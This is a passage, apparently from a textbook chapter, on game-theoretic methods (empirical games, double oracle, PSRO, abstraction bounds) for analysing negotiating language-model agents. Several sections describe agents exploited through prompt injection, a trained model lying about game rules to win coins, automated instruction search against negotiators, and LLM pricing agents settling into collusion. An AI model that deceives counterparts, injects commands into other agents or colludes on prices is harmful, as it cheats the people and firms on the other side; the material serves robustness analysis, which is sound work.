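A hardness theorem shows that no fast method works for every game in some family, but a particular game in that family, such as the bicycle sale, may still be easy to solve. The proofs use payoffs chosen to encode a satisfiability problem or a local search that takes many steps, and there is no reason to expect ordinary haggling to resemble either. Programs already play poker and Stratego well, even though both games are very large.

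Free text makes it easy to put a hard problem into a game. A buyer's agent could offer $80 to any seller's agent that solves a logic puzzle in its message. The payoffs are simple to compute, but finding a best response means solving the puzzle. So nobody can promise a method that quickly solves all games between agents that exchange text. Anyone who claims that a method works has to name the games it covers and show that they have structure that makes them easier to solve.

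Limits on the opponent can provide that structure. In *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022) study a learner who can sample from a known source of messages, and whose opponent can't make any message more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under that source. A buyer who samples 1,000 messages from a known model and sends the best one is such an opponent, with σ = 1/1000, because picking from 1,000 samples makes no message more than 1,000 times as likely.

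If the seller's agent decides deterministically whether to refuse, the number of best-response calls depends on ε, σ and the VC dimension of the instructions, which is at most log₂ 10^500, or 1,661. For ε = 0.1, the developer needs roughly 170 million calls, ignoring constants and logarithms, to do nearly as well as the best single instruction in hindsight. If the buyer can send any message, σ = 10^−500, and Block and colleagues' lower bound of about σ^(−1/2) is again 10^250. Each call may still take a lot of computation, and a buyer who builds attacks without sampling from the known model may not be bound by the limit that σ describes.

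The hardness of computing an equilibrium also limits what we can predict about agents that learn from experience. If they always reached an equilibrium quickly, simulating them would be a fast way to compute one. Chen and colleagues' lower bound shows that no process in which players try a limited number of actions per step can quickly approach a Nash equilibrium in every game with many players. We therefore can't assume that a market of agents has reached equilibrium prices just because it has run for a long time.

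A hostile buyer can't compute a best response either, but that doesn't give the developer a guarantee. The buyer needs only one message that gets this agent to sell for less than $40, not a best response or a method that works against every agent. Worst-case theorems don't establish how hard that message is to find.

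## Building a small game by simulation and searching for better responses

An analyst who can't solve the bicycle sale can still simulate it by having two agents haggle thousands of times and recording what each strategy earned against the other. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than two decades of work that builds games from such runs. It calls them empirical games, meaning that their payoffs come from a simulator instead of a written definition.

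The full procedure has six steps:

1. List a few candidate strategies for each player.
2. Run every combination of them many times.
3. Average the results to estimate the payoffs.
4. Solve the table for an equilibrium.
5. Search outside the list for a strategy that does better against that equilibrium.
6. If the search finds one, add it to the list and return to step 2.

After step 4, the analyst has an equilibrium among the listed strategies. Only the search in step 5 tests whether the list omits an important strategy, and free text makes that step much harder than the others.

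### Estimating the payoffs

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the first four steps with three bidders in three successive auctions. Each bidder bids a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to their winnings, and the strategies to choose from are the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. That makes 27 combinations, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only ten need simulating. Over 10,000 runs of each, a bidder earned 51.5 on average when all three used 0.3. A bidder who switched alone to 0.5 earned 44.2, and one who switched alone to 0.7 earned 28.9, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to use 0.3.

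With five bidders, everyone using 0.3 is not an equilibrium, because each bidder then earns 37.6 but one who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2. An analyst who simulates a sale between two agents should therefore be careful about applying the result to a market with 69.

A large market also has too many combinations to simulate. If 69 interchangeable agents each have ten strategies, there are about 180 billion combinations. Checking a proposed equilibrium takes far less work than simulating them all. To test whether all 69 agents using the same strategy is an equilibrium, the analyst needs only ten payoffs, one for an agent that keeps that strategy and one for a single agent switching to each of the nine alternatives.

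When strategies are numbers, the analyst can also estimate some payoffs without simulating them. For a bidder who uses 0.4 while the others use 0.3, averaging the payoffs of the two neighbouring strategies gives an estimate of 47.85, compared with 50.48 from simulation. Two prompts have no obvious midpoint, so an analyst of language-model agents usually has to run each prompt.

### How many runs the table needs

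A single run gives only a noisy estimate of a payoff. Take a zero-sum game with 20 strategies on each side and payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose the analyst wants to be 95 per cent confident that all 400 estimates are within 0.05 of the truth. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n runs is off by 0.05 or more with probability at most 2e^(−2n × 0.05²), or 2e^(−0.005n). The chance that at least one of the 400 estimates is off by that much is at most 400 times as large. The analyst therefore needs

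800 × e^(−0.005n) ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(16,000)/0.005 ≈ 1,940.

At 1,940 runs per entry, the whole table takes about 775,000 conversations.

An exact equilibrium of the estimated table is then a 0.1-equilibrium of the true 20 × 20 game. No switch gains anything in the table, but the table may understate the payoff from switching by 0.05 and overstate the payoff from staying by 0.05, so the true gain could be as much as 0.1. In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove general results of this kind and also show that, with high probability, every equilibrium of the true game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated one. Their estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicts, so 1,940 is a cautious figure.

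Halving the error to 0.025 takes four times as many runs. Extending the lists to 1,000 strategies a side raises the number of runs per entry only to about 3,500, but there are then a million entries, so the total is 3.5 billion runs. However many runs the analyst does, the figure of 0.1 covers only switches to the listed strategies.

### Double oracle, step by step

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, starts with a very short list and lets a best-response oracle extend it. A tiny version of the contest between the seller's developer and a hostile buyer can show how it works. Suppose there are only three defensive instructions and three attacks, and the seller's payoff is again the probability that its agent refuses to sell below its limit:

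| Seller's instruction | Attack: pose as the owner | Attack: fake valuation | Attack: bury the offer in small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore claims to be the owner | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ignore outside valuations | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reply in one sentence | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The algorithm starts with the top instruction and the attack that poses as the owner. In each round it solves the game on the current lists, then finds each player's best response over the full table. The seller's payoff against the buyer's best response is the amount the seller's current strategy guarantees. The seller's best response earns the most that any instruction could against the buyer's current strategy, and that payoff is an upper limit on the value of the full game.

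| Round | Instructions listed | Attacks listed | Value of the listed game | Seller's guarantee | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignore claims | Pose as owner | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Ignore claims | Pose as owner, fake valuation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Ignore claims, ignore valuations | Pose as owner, fake valuation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In round 1 the buyer's best response is the fake valuation, which joins the list. The seller then responds best by ignoring outside valuations. In round 3 the seller ignores claims with probability 0.4 and valuations with probability 0.6, while the buyer uses the two listed attacks equally often. The buyer's third attack, burying the offer in small talk, would raise the refusal rate to 0.66, and the seller's third instruction, replying in one sentence, would lower it to 0.45. Either switch would hurt the player who made it, so the algorithm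 stops with the value of the full game without ever listing these two options. In a much larger game whose equilibrium uses few strategies, the algorithm may leave out nearly all the available strategies.

The result is reliable only if each search finds the best response. Suppose the buyer has a fourth attack, a hidden command that the seller refuses only one time in ten under either listed instruction. If the buyer's search misses it, the algorithm stops in the same place and reports a guarantee of 0.6 when the true figure is 0.1. If the seller's search misses a good instruction, the upper limit is too low and the developer underestimates what a better defence could achieve.

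### From double oracle to PSRO

Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends double oracle to games where nobody can calculate payoffs or best responses exactly. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes the standard form, which estimates payoffs from simulated runs and finds responses with reinforcement learning, a method that trains an agent by trial and error on its rewards. According to *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), the oracle's role is to return a strong strategy, not a provably best one. A strategy can be a neural network, a program or an instruction such as a tone to adopt.

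The analyst also has to decide which mixture of listed opponents the oracle should respond to. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives two common choices: an equilibrium of the current table, or equal weights on all listed opponents. The choice affects which strategies the search finds next.

*Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) tests this on a bargaining game that resembles the bicycle sale. Two players with private valuations divide a set of items, and each in turn can accept, walk away or make an offer. Each also has a private fallback if talks fail, and can reveal whether its value is high or low. The paper's version of PSRO builds a small game tree instead of a table, and a single branch of the tree can stand for a whole learned policy.

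With a game tree, the analyst can solve for a subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out threats that a player would not carry out. A seller's agent makes such a threat if it vows to reject any offer under $75 but would still gain by accepting $60. PSRO approached equilibrium faster when its new strategies were responses to subgame perfect equilibria rather than ordinary Nash equilibria. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) reports a similar benefit from a refinement that also constrains what players believe about each other's private information. The players in these experiments made structured offers and exchanged no free text.

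### Language models as oracles

A language model can act as the oracle by reading a description of the opponents and writing a reply. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) builds such a method, PSROLM, around the 2023 model Llama-2-70B. PSROLM starts with two random strategies and solves the game between them. It then draws an opponent from the equilibrium mixture and asks the model for a reply, repeating this step several times. It adds the most common reply to its list of strategies and repeats the cycle with the longer list.

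The oracle is therefore given one opponent at a time, not the whole mixture. A reply that does fairly well against every opponent can score higher against the mixture than replies that each do very well against one, but the oracle is never prompted to find one. PSROLM also adds the most frequent reply without checking that it scores best.

Kempinski and colleagues used games small enough that exploitability could be calculated exactly. In Colonel Blotto, players divide troops between battlefields and try to win more battlefields than their opponent. This version had 45 possible divisions. In the tennis coach game, each coach chooses the order in which four players of different ability compete. In the all-pay auction, every bidder pays their bid, but only the highest bidder wins the prize. The table compares PSROLM with two simpler loops, one that responds only to the latest strategy and one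 that responds to an equal mixture of all earlier strategies.

| Exploitability (lower is better) | Respond to the latest | Respond to all equally | PSROLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis coach | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

Responding only to the latest strategy did badly because the strategies cycled. In Colonel Blotto, each new strategy beat the one before it, and the sequence repeated every three rounds. PSROLM was clearly best in the auction but much worse than the equal mixture in the tennis game. In Colonel Blotto, PSROLM's exploitability fell for a while, then rose quickly once the researchers began dropping old strategies to save computation. Removing old strategies lets old weaknesses return, even when those strategies beat nothing currently being played.

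A theorem in the same paper guarantees that a simplified PSROLM eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium of any finite game, provided the model gives every strategy some chance of appearing. The proof relies on the list eventually containing every strategy, so the guarantee is reassuring for a game with 45 strategies but useless for one with 10^500. Common sampling settings also violate the theorem's assumption, because they set the probability of unlikely words to zero.

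### Responses written as code

In Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, the oracle writes a complete program. Each round starts by running the listed programs against each other and solving the table. A prompt then gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of the game and either the code of the opponents in the equilibrium or a summary of it. The model replies with a Python program that plays the whole game, and the program joins the list. The researchers ran 20 rounds and compared three ways of producing each program:

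- A single attempt uses whatever the model writes first.
- Repeated revision tests the program against the current mixture. If it loses on average, the model gets its score and tries again, up to ten times.
- Evolutionary search uses a system called AlphaEvolve, which keeps many versions, asks the model to modify them and favours those that score well.

The main test was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws against 43 programs from past competitions. The programs ranged from one that always plays rock to the competition winners, which track an opponent's habits with many predictors at once. Hennes and colleagues measured the average margin of victory against the 43 programs. They also measured the margin of defeat against the most damaging one, and call this margin exploitability within the population. The aggregate score is the average margin of victory minus this exploitability.

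| Method | Average margin | Worst loss | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Space, evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Code-Space, repeated revision | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Code-Space, single attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Q-learning | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B choosing every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
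| Chinchilla 70B choosing every throw | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

All three Code-Space versions beat PSRO with neural networks on every measure, and beat Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, on the aggregate score. The best of them roughly matched Gemma but did worse than Chinchilla and contextual regret minimisation, a method that learns from what its past choices could have earned. Q-learning and regret minimisation also had smaller worst losses than any Code-Space version. The finished programs have the advantage of needing no model calls, while the two language-model players need 1,000 per match.

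Information about the opponents made a large difference. When the model received none, its single-attempt programs still won by 135.3 on average, but their worst loss was 614.2. The version of repeated revision in the table showed the model the code of the five opponents with the most weight in the equilibrium, which generally worked better than showing every opponent above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts almost all its weight on the newest program, and a model that sees only that program writes a narrow reply to it.

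The worst loss in this test can understate a program's exploitability, because nobody designed the 43 opponents to beat these particular programs. If a program doesn't randomise, an opponent that can read the program's code could predict every throw and win all 1,000.

The second test, a simplified poker game played for 100 hands, has a similar limitation. Evolutionary search had a worst loss of 4.4 and an aggregate score of 44.9, ahead of 39.8 for CFR+, a method that computes near-equilibrium play. But the test used only three opponents: one that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and CFR+ itself. The losses came against CFR+, which plays the same strategy every hand. An opponent that adapted to exploit weaknesses could probably win more than 4.4.

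The main advantage of code for an analyst may be that people can read it. The strongest rock-paper-scissors program combined 32 predictors of the opponent's next throw and gave far more weight to those that had recently been right. Reading a better response written as code can show what kind of strategy the original list was missing, which a payoff table can't show.

### Training an agent to exploit another

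A searcher can also learn from repeated play against its target. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using a game called Trust-and-Split in which two agents divide ten coins. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one free-text message and then states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. They see each other's hands and requests before the next round, so a lie can have consequences.

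The target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model released in 2025, running at low reasoning effort and with its parameters fixed. The searcher was Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its own payoff. It did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to gain at the larger model's expense, and the gap kept widening. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In the example Piche and colleagues examined, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not consider whether its opponent might be lying. The results are averaged over three training runs, and a single run against GPT-5 nano showed the same pattern.

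The same kind of searcher failed against agents trained with Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an agent repeat whatever raised its own payoff. Advantage Alignment adds a term that reinforces actions that also help the opponent when the agent has recently done well, and discourages them when it has done badly. These agents mostly cooperate, punish greed and return to cooperation when the opponent does. Over eight training runs, a searcher trained against them learned to cooperate because that gave it the highest payoff.

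Results against fixed opponents show that Advantage Alignment agents do not cooperate unconditionally. Agents that had learned to maximise the two players' total payoff earned 17.5 per round against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2 against greedy agents' 30.0, close to the 27.5 that two greedy agents earn from each other. However, two of the method's eight training runs in this game produced greedy agents, and all three attempts to apply it to another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down during training.

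### What a failed search shows

The successful search gives a lower bound on exploitability, since GPT-OSS-120B, at that setting, can lose at least as much as it lost in the experiment. A stronger searcher could only raise that figure. The failed search against Advantage Alignment agents shows only that training one 7-billion-parameter model with one method, for about 12 hours on a single processor per run, produced nothing better than cooperation, so it gives no upper bound. Piche and colleagues accordingly describe the robustness as empirical, not as a worst-case guarantee.

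A failed search provides some statistical evidence if it samples from a fixed source. If n independent messages from one model all fail, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the model produces a successful message less than about 3/n of the time, which is once in 1,000 after 3,000 failures. But this bound applies only to that model with that prompt, and a different source might succeed half the time. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, changed from a poor searcher to a good one within about 50 training steps. An analyst who had tested GPT-OSS-120B only against the untrained version could easily have concluded that GPT-OSS-120B was hard to exploit.

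A failed search is therefore the best evidence when the analyst has also shown that the searcher works. The analyst can test whether it finds a known, similarly hard-to-find weakness in another agent. Timbers and colleagues ran this kind of test in simplified poker, where their trained searcher missed almost a third of the available gain. Piche and colleagues' searcher succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, which similarly shows that it could exploit at least one capable model.

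### When to stop searching

With exact payoffs and a perfect oracle, the algorithm stops when neither player can improve their payoff by changing strategy. In practice, analysts need another stopping rule, and each of the usual ones can end the search too early.

Code-Space Response Oracles ran for a fixed 20 rounds. This makes the amount of computation predictable, but the researchers choose the number, and it doesn't depend on whether better responses remain. A version of PSROLM stops as soon as the model suggests a response already on the list. Kempinski and colleagues note that it may stop while a better response exists. They recommend asking for more suggestions each time, which helps if the model can produce the missing response at all.

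In *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes and revises a program until it wins more than 60 per cent of its matches against a pool of earlier programs. The program then joins the pool, and the process ends when the programs stop improving. The threshold filters out weak programs, but repeated attempts make it less reliable. If each test consisted of 20 matches, a program no better than its opponents would have a 13 per cent chance of getting the 13 wins needed to pass. Over ten revisions that changed nothing important, the chance of at least one passing would be 76 per cent. Testing the winner again on new matches removes this bias.

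The same caution applies when the analyst decides whether a new response is better. If every payoff estimate may be off by 0.05, an apparent gain of less than 0.1 could be noise. Requiring a gain of at least 0.1 would avoid mistaking noise for improvement, but the analyst then can't claim an equilibrium more precise than 0.1.

A search can keep producing strategies that beat their predecessors without making overall progress. In Kempinski and colleagues' Colonel Blotto games, a strategy that beat its predecessor could lose to the one before that. When the search stops finding improvements, it may be because no better strategy exists or because the model has failed to find one. The analyst can try to distinguish the two by having a new searcher, such as a different model, a person or an agent trained by reinforcement learning, look for a better response to the final mixture of strategies.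 If the new searcher finds a large gain, the original search stopped too early.

### When one model writes all the candidates

An outside searcher matters most when a single language model has written every strategy on the list. The model's habits may limit what it proposes, and if it writes for both players, neither side will exploit the habits they share. When Kempinski and colleagues asked Llama-2-70B directly for Colonel Blotto strategies, 12 of the 13 it favoured were easy to beat. The two most common each left two battlefields empty, so they could never do better than a draw. The researchers could see what the model was neglecting because the game had only 45 possible strategies. In the bicycle sale, an analyst would see only the messages the model wrote.

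The bias can enter earlier, when a model decides what the moves are. In *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026) used language models to build games about irrigation and fishing in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia. In one version, the model read a description of the system, chose the games using a list of textbook examples and picked the farmers' strategies. In another, an expert could correct the games, and standard software computed the equilibria. Shi and colleagues warn that a model may reduce water use to a choice between "high" and "low" even though a farmer can take any amount. An equilibrium of that two-move game doesn't rule out that a farmer would gain by taking slightly more than "low". The approaches they compared, which also included ordinary simulations without equilibria, produced very different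 patterns of collective behaviour.

Using several models to write candidate strategies helps if the models tend to produce different ones. The analyst can check whether each model helps by adding one model's strategies at a time and noting whether the equilibrium changes. If a fifth model's strategies never enter the equilibrium, for example, the list may be adequate for predicting agents built on similar models, but this is still weak evidence about an attacker who uses other methods.

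### A worked example: collusion between pricing agents

Earlier experiments had shown that some pricing algorithms learn to collude, but mostly when both firms used the same algorithm with the same settings. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) used an empirical game to test whether firms would choose algorithms that collude when each could choose its own. Two firms repeatedly set prices and see each other's previous price. A collusion index measures their average profit, from 0 per cent at the competitive level to 100 per cent at the monopoly level.

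The study could not list every possible pricing policy, so it trained 1,000 policies with Q-learning and sorted them by how well they colluded with their training partners and how they fared against a best-responding opponent. "Colluding" policies did well with their partners but were easy to exploit, "robust colluding" policies did well on both tests, and "less colluding" policies achieved little collusion. Each of the ten strategies in the empirical game combines one of these categories, or a random starting policy, with a speed at which the policy keeps adapting.

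To fill in the table, they drew one policy for each strategy and ran every pairing from 100 starting prices, then repeated this for a total of 40 draws. With 55 distinct pairings, that makes about 220,000 matches. They repeated the draws because two policies for the same strategy can behave differently, which extra runs of a single policy would not reveal. They measured payoffs over 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

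When both firms had a unit cost of 1, the only equilibrium without randomisation was for both to start with a colluding policy and adapt quickly, which gave a collusion index of about 70 per cent. An equilibrium that mixed colluding and robust colluding strategies reached about 50 per cent. When one firm's cost fell to 0.8, the lower-cost firm chose less colluding policies and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found an index of 75.9 per cent despite a larger cost difference, but they had given both firms the same algorithm and settings.

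The results also depended on which strategies were included. Luo and colleagues built a second game from UCB, an algorithm that favours prices that have earned well or rarely been tried. With only UCB strategies available, collusion was higher than under Q-learning. They then added one Q-learning strategy with a random starting policy. Most of the other Q-learning strategies had outperformed it in the first game, but it did well enough against UCB to become part of the equilibrium. The original UCB equilibrium had been stable only because the game included no strategy that could exploit it.

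A third game used GPT-5 mini as the pricing agent. Each strategy combined a history of earlier play with an optional hint about how to adapt, and the researchers selected six combinations. The game had two equilibria without randomisation, and the agents earned close to the full monopoly profit in both. In one, each agent had a history of playing against tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move, and a hint to predict and respond to the other firm's strategy. In the other, each had a history of playing against a robust colluding policy and no hint.

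GPT-5 mini with neither history nor hint usually set the competitive price. An analyst who had listed only this plain model would have predicted competition, but including all six strategies leads to a prediction of collusion. The payoff estimates behind that prediction are much less precise than those for Q-learning. To limit the cost, Luo and colleagues allowed only four prices and 50 rounds, with 40 runs per pairing. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the estimates only to within about 0.3 of the payoff range at 95 per cent joint confidence. The confidence intervals they report are much narrower, and the plain model's disadvantage against the equilibrium is well outside them. But nobody searched for a seventh strategy, such as an agent trained to undercut these six, so the collusive outcome is known to be stable only against the other five.

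## Grouping actions into classes: when the smaller game can be trusted

Luo and colleagues use randomly drawn policies to represent categories of pricing policy. An analyst can do the same with messages by sorting the 10^500 possible texts into a few classes, choosing one text to represent each class and solving the game restricted to those texts. Game theorists call this smaller game an abstraction. A computer can solve it quickly, but the solution may be far from an equilibrium of the full game.

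### The parts of an abstraction

For a single round of messages, an abstraction has four parts:

1. A partition puts every text a player could send into exactly one class.
2. A class representative, r(m), stands for every text m in its class.
3. The smaller game lets players send only representatives, with the payoffs those texts have in the full game.
4. A mapping turns the solution back into behaviour. It specifies which texts to send when the solution calls for a class, and how to treat an incoming text that is not a representative.

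Poker researchers call the first half of the mapping lifting. A lifted strategy gives each class the same total probability as the solution does, but may divide that probability among the texts in the class in any way. They call the second half action translation. A poker program that knows only pot-sized bets might treat a bet of five chips into a pot of four as a bet of four. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, point out that an opponent can choose bet sizes that make such a program misjudge how many chips are in the pot.

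An abstraction can limit what a player may do, or merge situations that the player could otherwise tell apart. Grouping messages does both, because it limits what one agent can send and merges messages that the agent reading them could otherwise tell apart.

### The δ bound

Suppose that replacing any of a player's own texts by its representative changes that player's expected payoff by at most δ when the others send only representatives. Let σ be an equilibrium of the smaller game, σ₋ᵢ the other players' part of it, and U the payoff it gives player i. If player i sends some other text m, then

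u(m, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ u(r(m), σ₋ᵢ) + δ ≤ U + δ

The first step is the assumption about δ. The second holds because player i could already choose r(m) in the smaller game, where switching from the equilibrium gains nothing. So player i can gain at most δ by switching to any text or random mixture of texts, and an equilibrium among representatives is a δ-equilibrium of the full game. For an ε-equilibrium of the smaller game, the bound becomes δ + ε.

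The assumption is stronger than necessary, because the proof uses only texts that do better than their representatives, and only their payoffs against the other players' equilibrium mixture. The analyst can therefore solve the smaller game first and then measure δ against that one mixture. The measurement can average over the other players' actions, but it has to take the maximum over the player's own texts, because a player who deviates will pick the best one.

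A deployed agent rarely sends the representative word for word. A language model told to be friendly writes a different friendly message each time, and these messages may earn up to δ less than the representative. The other agent's texts vary too. Let η be the most this variation can change the player's payoff, whatever the player does. The player may then earn up to δ + η less than U by staying and up to δ + η more than U by switching, so the bound becomes 2δ + 2η.

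The analyst can avoid the extra terms by using the model's own random choice of text to represent each class. Each payoff in the smaller game is then an average over many sampled texts, and the original proof works unchanged. δ becomes the gap between the payoff of the best text in a class and the class's average payoff. The result applies only to agents that write as the sampled model does.

### Three kinds of sales message

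Suppose each agent in the bicycle sale opens with one message, and then the two haggle as usual. The analyst sorts the seller's openings into three classes and the buyer's into two. The table gives invented average gains in dollars, with the seller's first.

| | Buyer: friendly | Buyer: firm |
|---|---|---|
| Seller: friendly | 18, 20 | 12, 24 |
| Seller: firm | 22, 14 | 13, 15 |
| Seller: cites recent sales | 21, 17 | 16, 18 |

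The buyer does better with a firm opening whatever the seller sends, and the seller's best response is to cite recent sales. This pair of strategies is the only equilibrium. Each sale creates $40 of gains, so their combined payoff of $34 means that 85 per cent of these negotiations end in a sale. The average sale price is about $59.

If δ is $1, neither agent can gain more than $1 by sending any other text in these classes. Most of the seller's texts can't gain anything, because against a firm buyer another friendly opening earns at most $13 and another firm one at most $14, both below the $16 from citing sales. A friendly text could beat its representative by $4 and the equilibrium would still hold, so the analyst should test most carefully the classes that already earn nearly as much as the equilibrium choice. If both agents vary their texts and η is also $1, the general bound is $4.

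### One message that empties the bound

Suppose one of the seller's possible messages lists recent sales but also contains a prompt injection that makes the buyer's agent agree to pay its full limit of $80, so the seller gains $40. Grouping by topic puts this message in the same class as the others that cite sales. The representative of that class earns $16 against a firm buyer, which is $24 less, so δ rises from $1 to $24.

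The theorem remains true, but it no longer rules out any gain the seller could make by switching. Its bound now allows a gain of up to $24, and the seller could never have gained more than that because no sale within the buyer's limit pays the seller more than $40.

If the seller's model wrote this message once in a million attempts, it would raise the class average by about two thousandths of a cent, and an analyst who sampled 1,000 messages would almost certainly miss it. Once the analyst knows about the message, the analyst can put it in its own class, and δ returns to $1. In the new equilibrium, the seller always sends that message and the bicycle sells for $80. Other messages like it may still be hidden in the remaining classes, and a guarantee against them requires a different method.

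There is good evidence that payoff gaps this large occur. In *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated how to divide 100 units, using free-form messages and structured offers. Each side had a private cost of 30, so a deal created a joint surplus of 40. An automated search repeatedly rewrote one side's instructions and kept the versions that earned most. Before the search, that side's average surplus was between 20 and 22 against each of six target models, about half the total. Afterwards it was between 39 and 65, and it exceeded 40 against five of the six models, so those five received less than their costs on average. GPT-OSS-120B received an average of 5 units, a loss of 25. The search may have changed the offers as well as the wording, but the targets, rules and costs stayed the same.

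*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) isolates the effect of wording by changing only the other party's language. It counts as a breach, for example, disclosing a sensitive fact that the negotiation didn't require. Injected instructions raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points and attempts to extract information raised it by 4, while urgency and appeals to authority had no clear effect. An analyst who grouped all four tactics into one class and chose an urgent message to represent it would wrongly conclude that none of them clearly affects breaches.

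The size of δ also depends on what the payoffs measure. In the contest described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), an entry that used prompt injection to make opponents reveal their positions claimed more value than any other, but ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for opponent satisfaction. The injected message was therefore a much better deviation if payoffs count only value claimed than if they also count opponent satisfaction, as the official ranking did.

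### More classes can make the strategy worse

An analyst with a large δ will naturally want to use more classes. However, poker research has shown that a finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable strategy. Waugh and colleagues illustrate this with a zero-sum game in which the entries are Row's payoffs:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

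In the full game, Row's best strategy is to play B with probability 8/9, which guarantees 5.33. Suppose the analyst starts with only a and b on Column's list, then adds c.

| Column's listed moves | Row's probability of B at equilibrium | Value of the listed game | Row's guarantee in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | Anything from 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
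| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Listing three of Column's moves gives Row a lower guarantee than any equilibrium of the two-move game. Move c does well against B, so Row shifts towards A, but A earns nothing against the missing move d. Extending Row's list can also lower its guarantee. If Column can play only c and Row only B, Row's guarantee in the full game is 5. Once Row can also play A, it switches to A to earn 8 instead of 5, and its guarantee falls to 0.

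The δ bound holds throughout this example. If c starts in a class represented by a, and d in one represented by b, then δ is 4, because swapping d for b changes Column's payoff by 4 when Row plays B. Giving c its own class leaves δ at 4. The bound limits Column's gain but doesn't show which of two strategies is safer for Row.

Waugh and colleagues also found that drawing finer distinctions in the smaller game can make the resulting strategy more exploitable. They tested this in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game small enough to solve exactly. When neither player could distinguish a jack from a queen in their own hand, the resulting strategy was exploitable by 272 thousandths of a bet per hand. When both could tell all three ranks apart, the figure rose to 360. In a version without fixed bet sizes, allowing pot-sized bets as well as all-in bets raised exploitability from 238 to 373.

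They also proved that if the smaller game leaves the opponent unrestricted, giving the player finer classes or more actions never makes the player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable. This supports the earlier plan of letting the seller choose from a short list of prompts and the buyer write any text, although solving that game requires finding a best response over all the buyer's possible texts.

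In larger games, using finer groups for both sides usually helps. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, sorted hands in limit Texas hold'em into 5, 8 or 12 groups at each stage. They chose one of these groupings for each side, which gave nine strategies. They then measured each strategy's exploitability, in thousandths of a big blind per game, and its average winnings against the nine.

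| Groups for the player | Groups for the modelled opponent | Exploitability | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 317 | −16 |
| 8 | 8 | 313 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 289 | 16 |
| 5 | 12 | 234 | −20 |
| 12 | 5 | 436 | 19 |

The last two rows show that where to add detail depends on what the model is for. Modelling the opponent in more detail than the player gave a safer strategy that won less. Doing the reverse gave the highest winnings and the highest exploitability. A seller who expects ordinary buyers should therefore use the extra classes for the seller's own actions, while one who fears a hostile buyer should use them for the buyer's actions.

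Success against real opponents can hide serious weaknesses. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) tested poker programs, including the second- and third-best performers in that year's competition. Against a worst-case opponent, all of them would have lost more than a player who folds every hand. Programs that grouped cards would have lost over three big blinds per hand. Programs that didn't group cards had room for only a few bet sizes, and an opponent could exploit that limit heavily too.

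### Bounds for prices and for longer games

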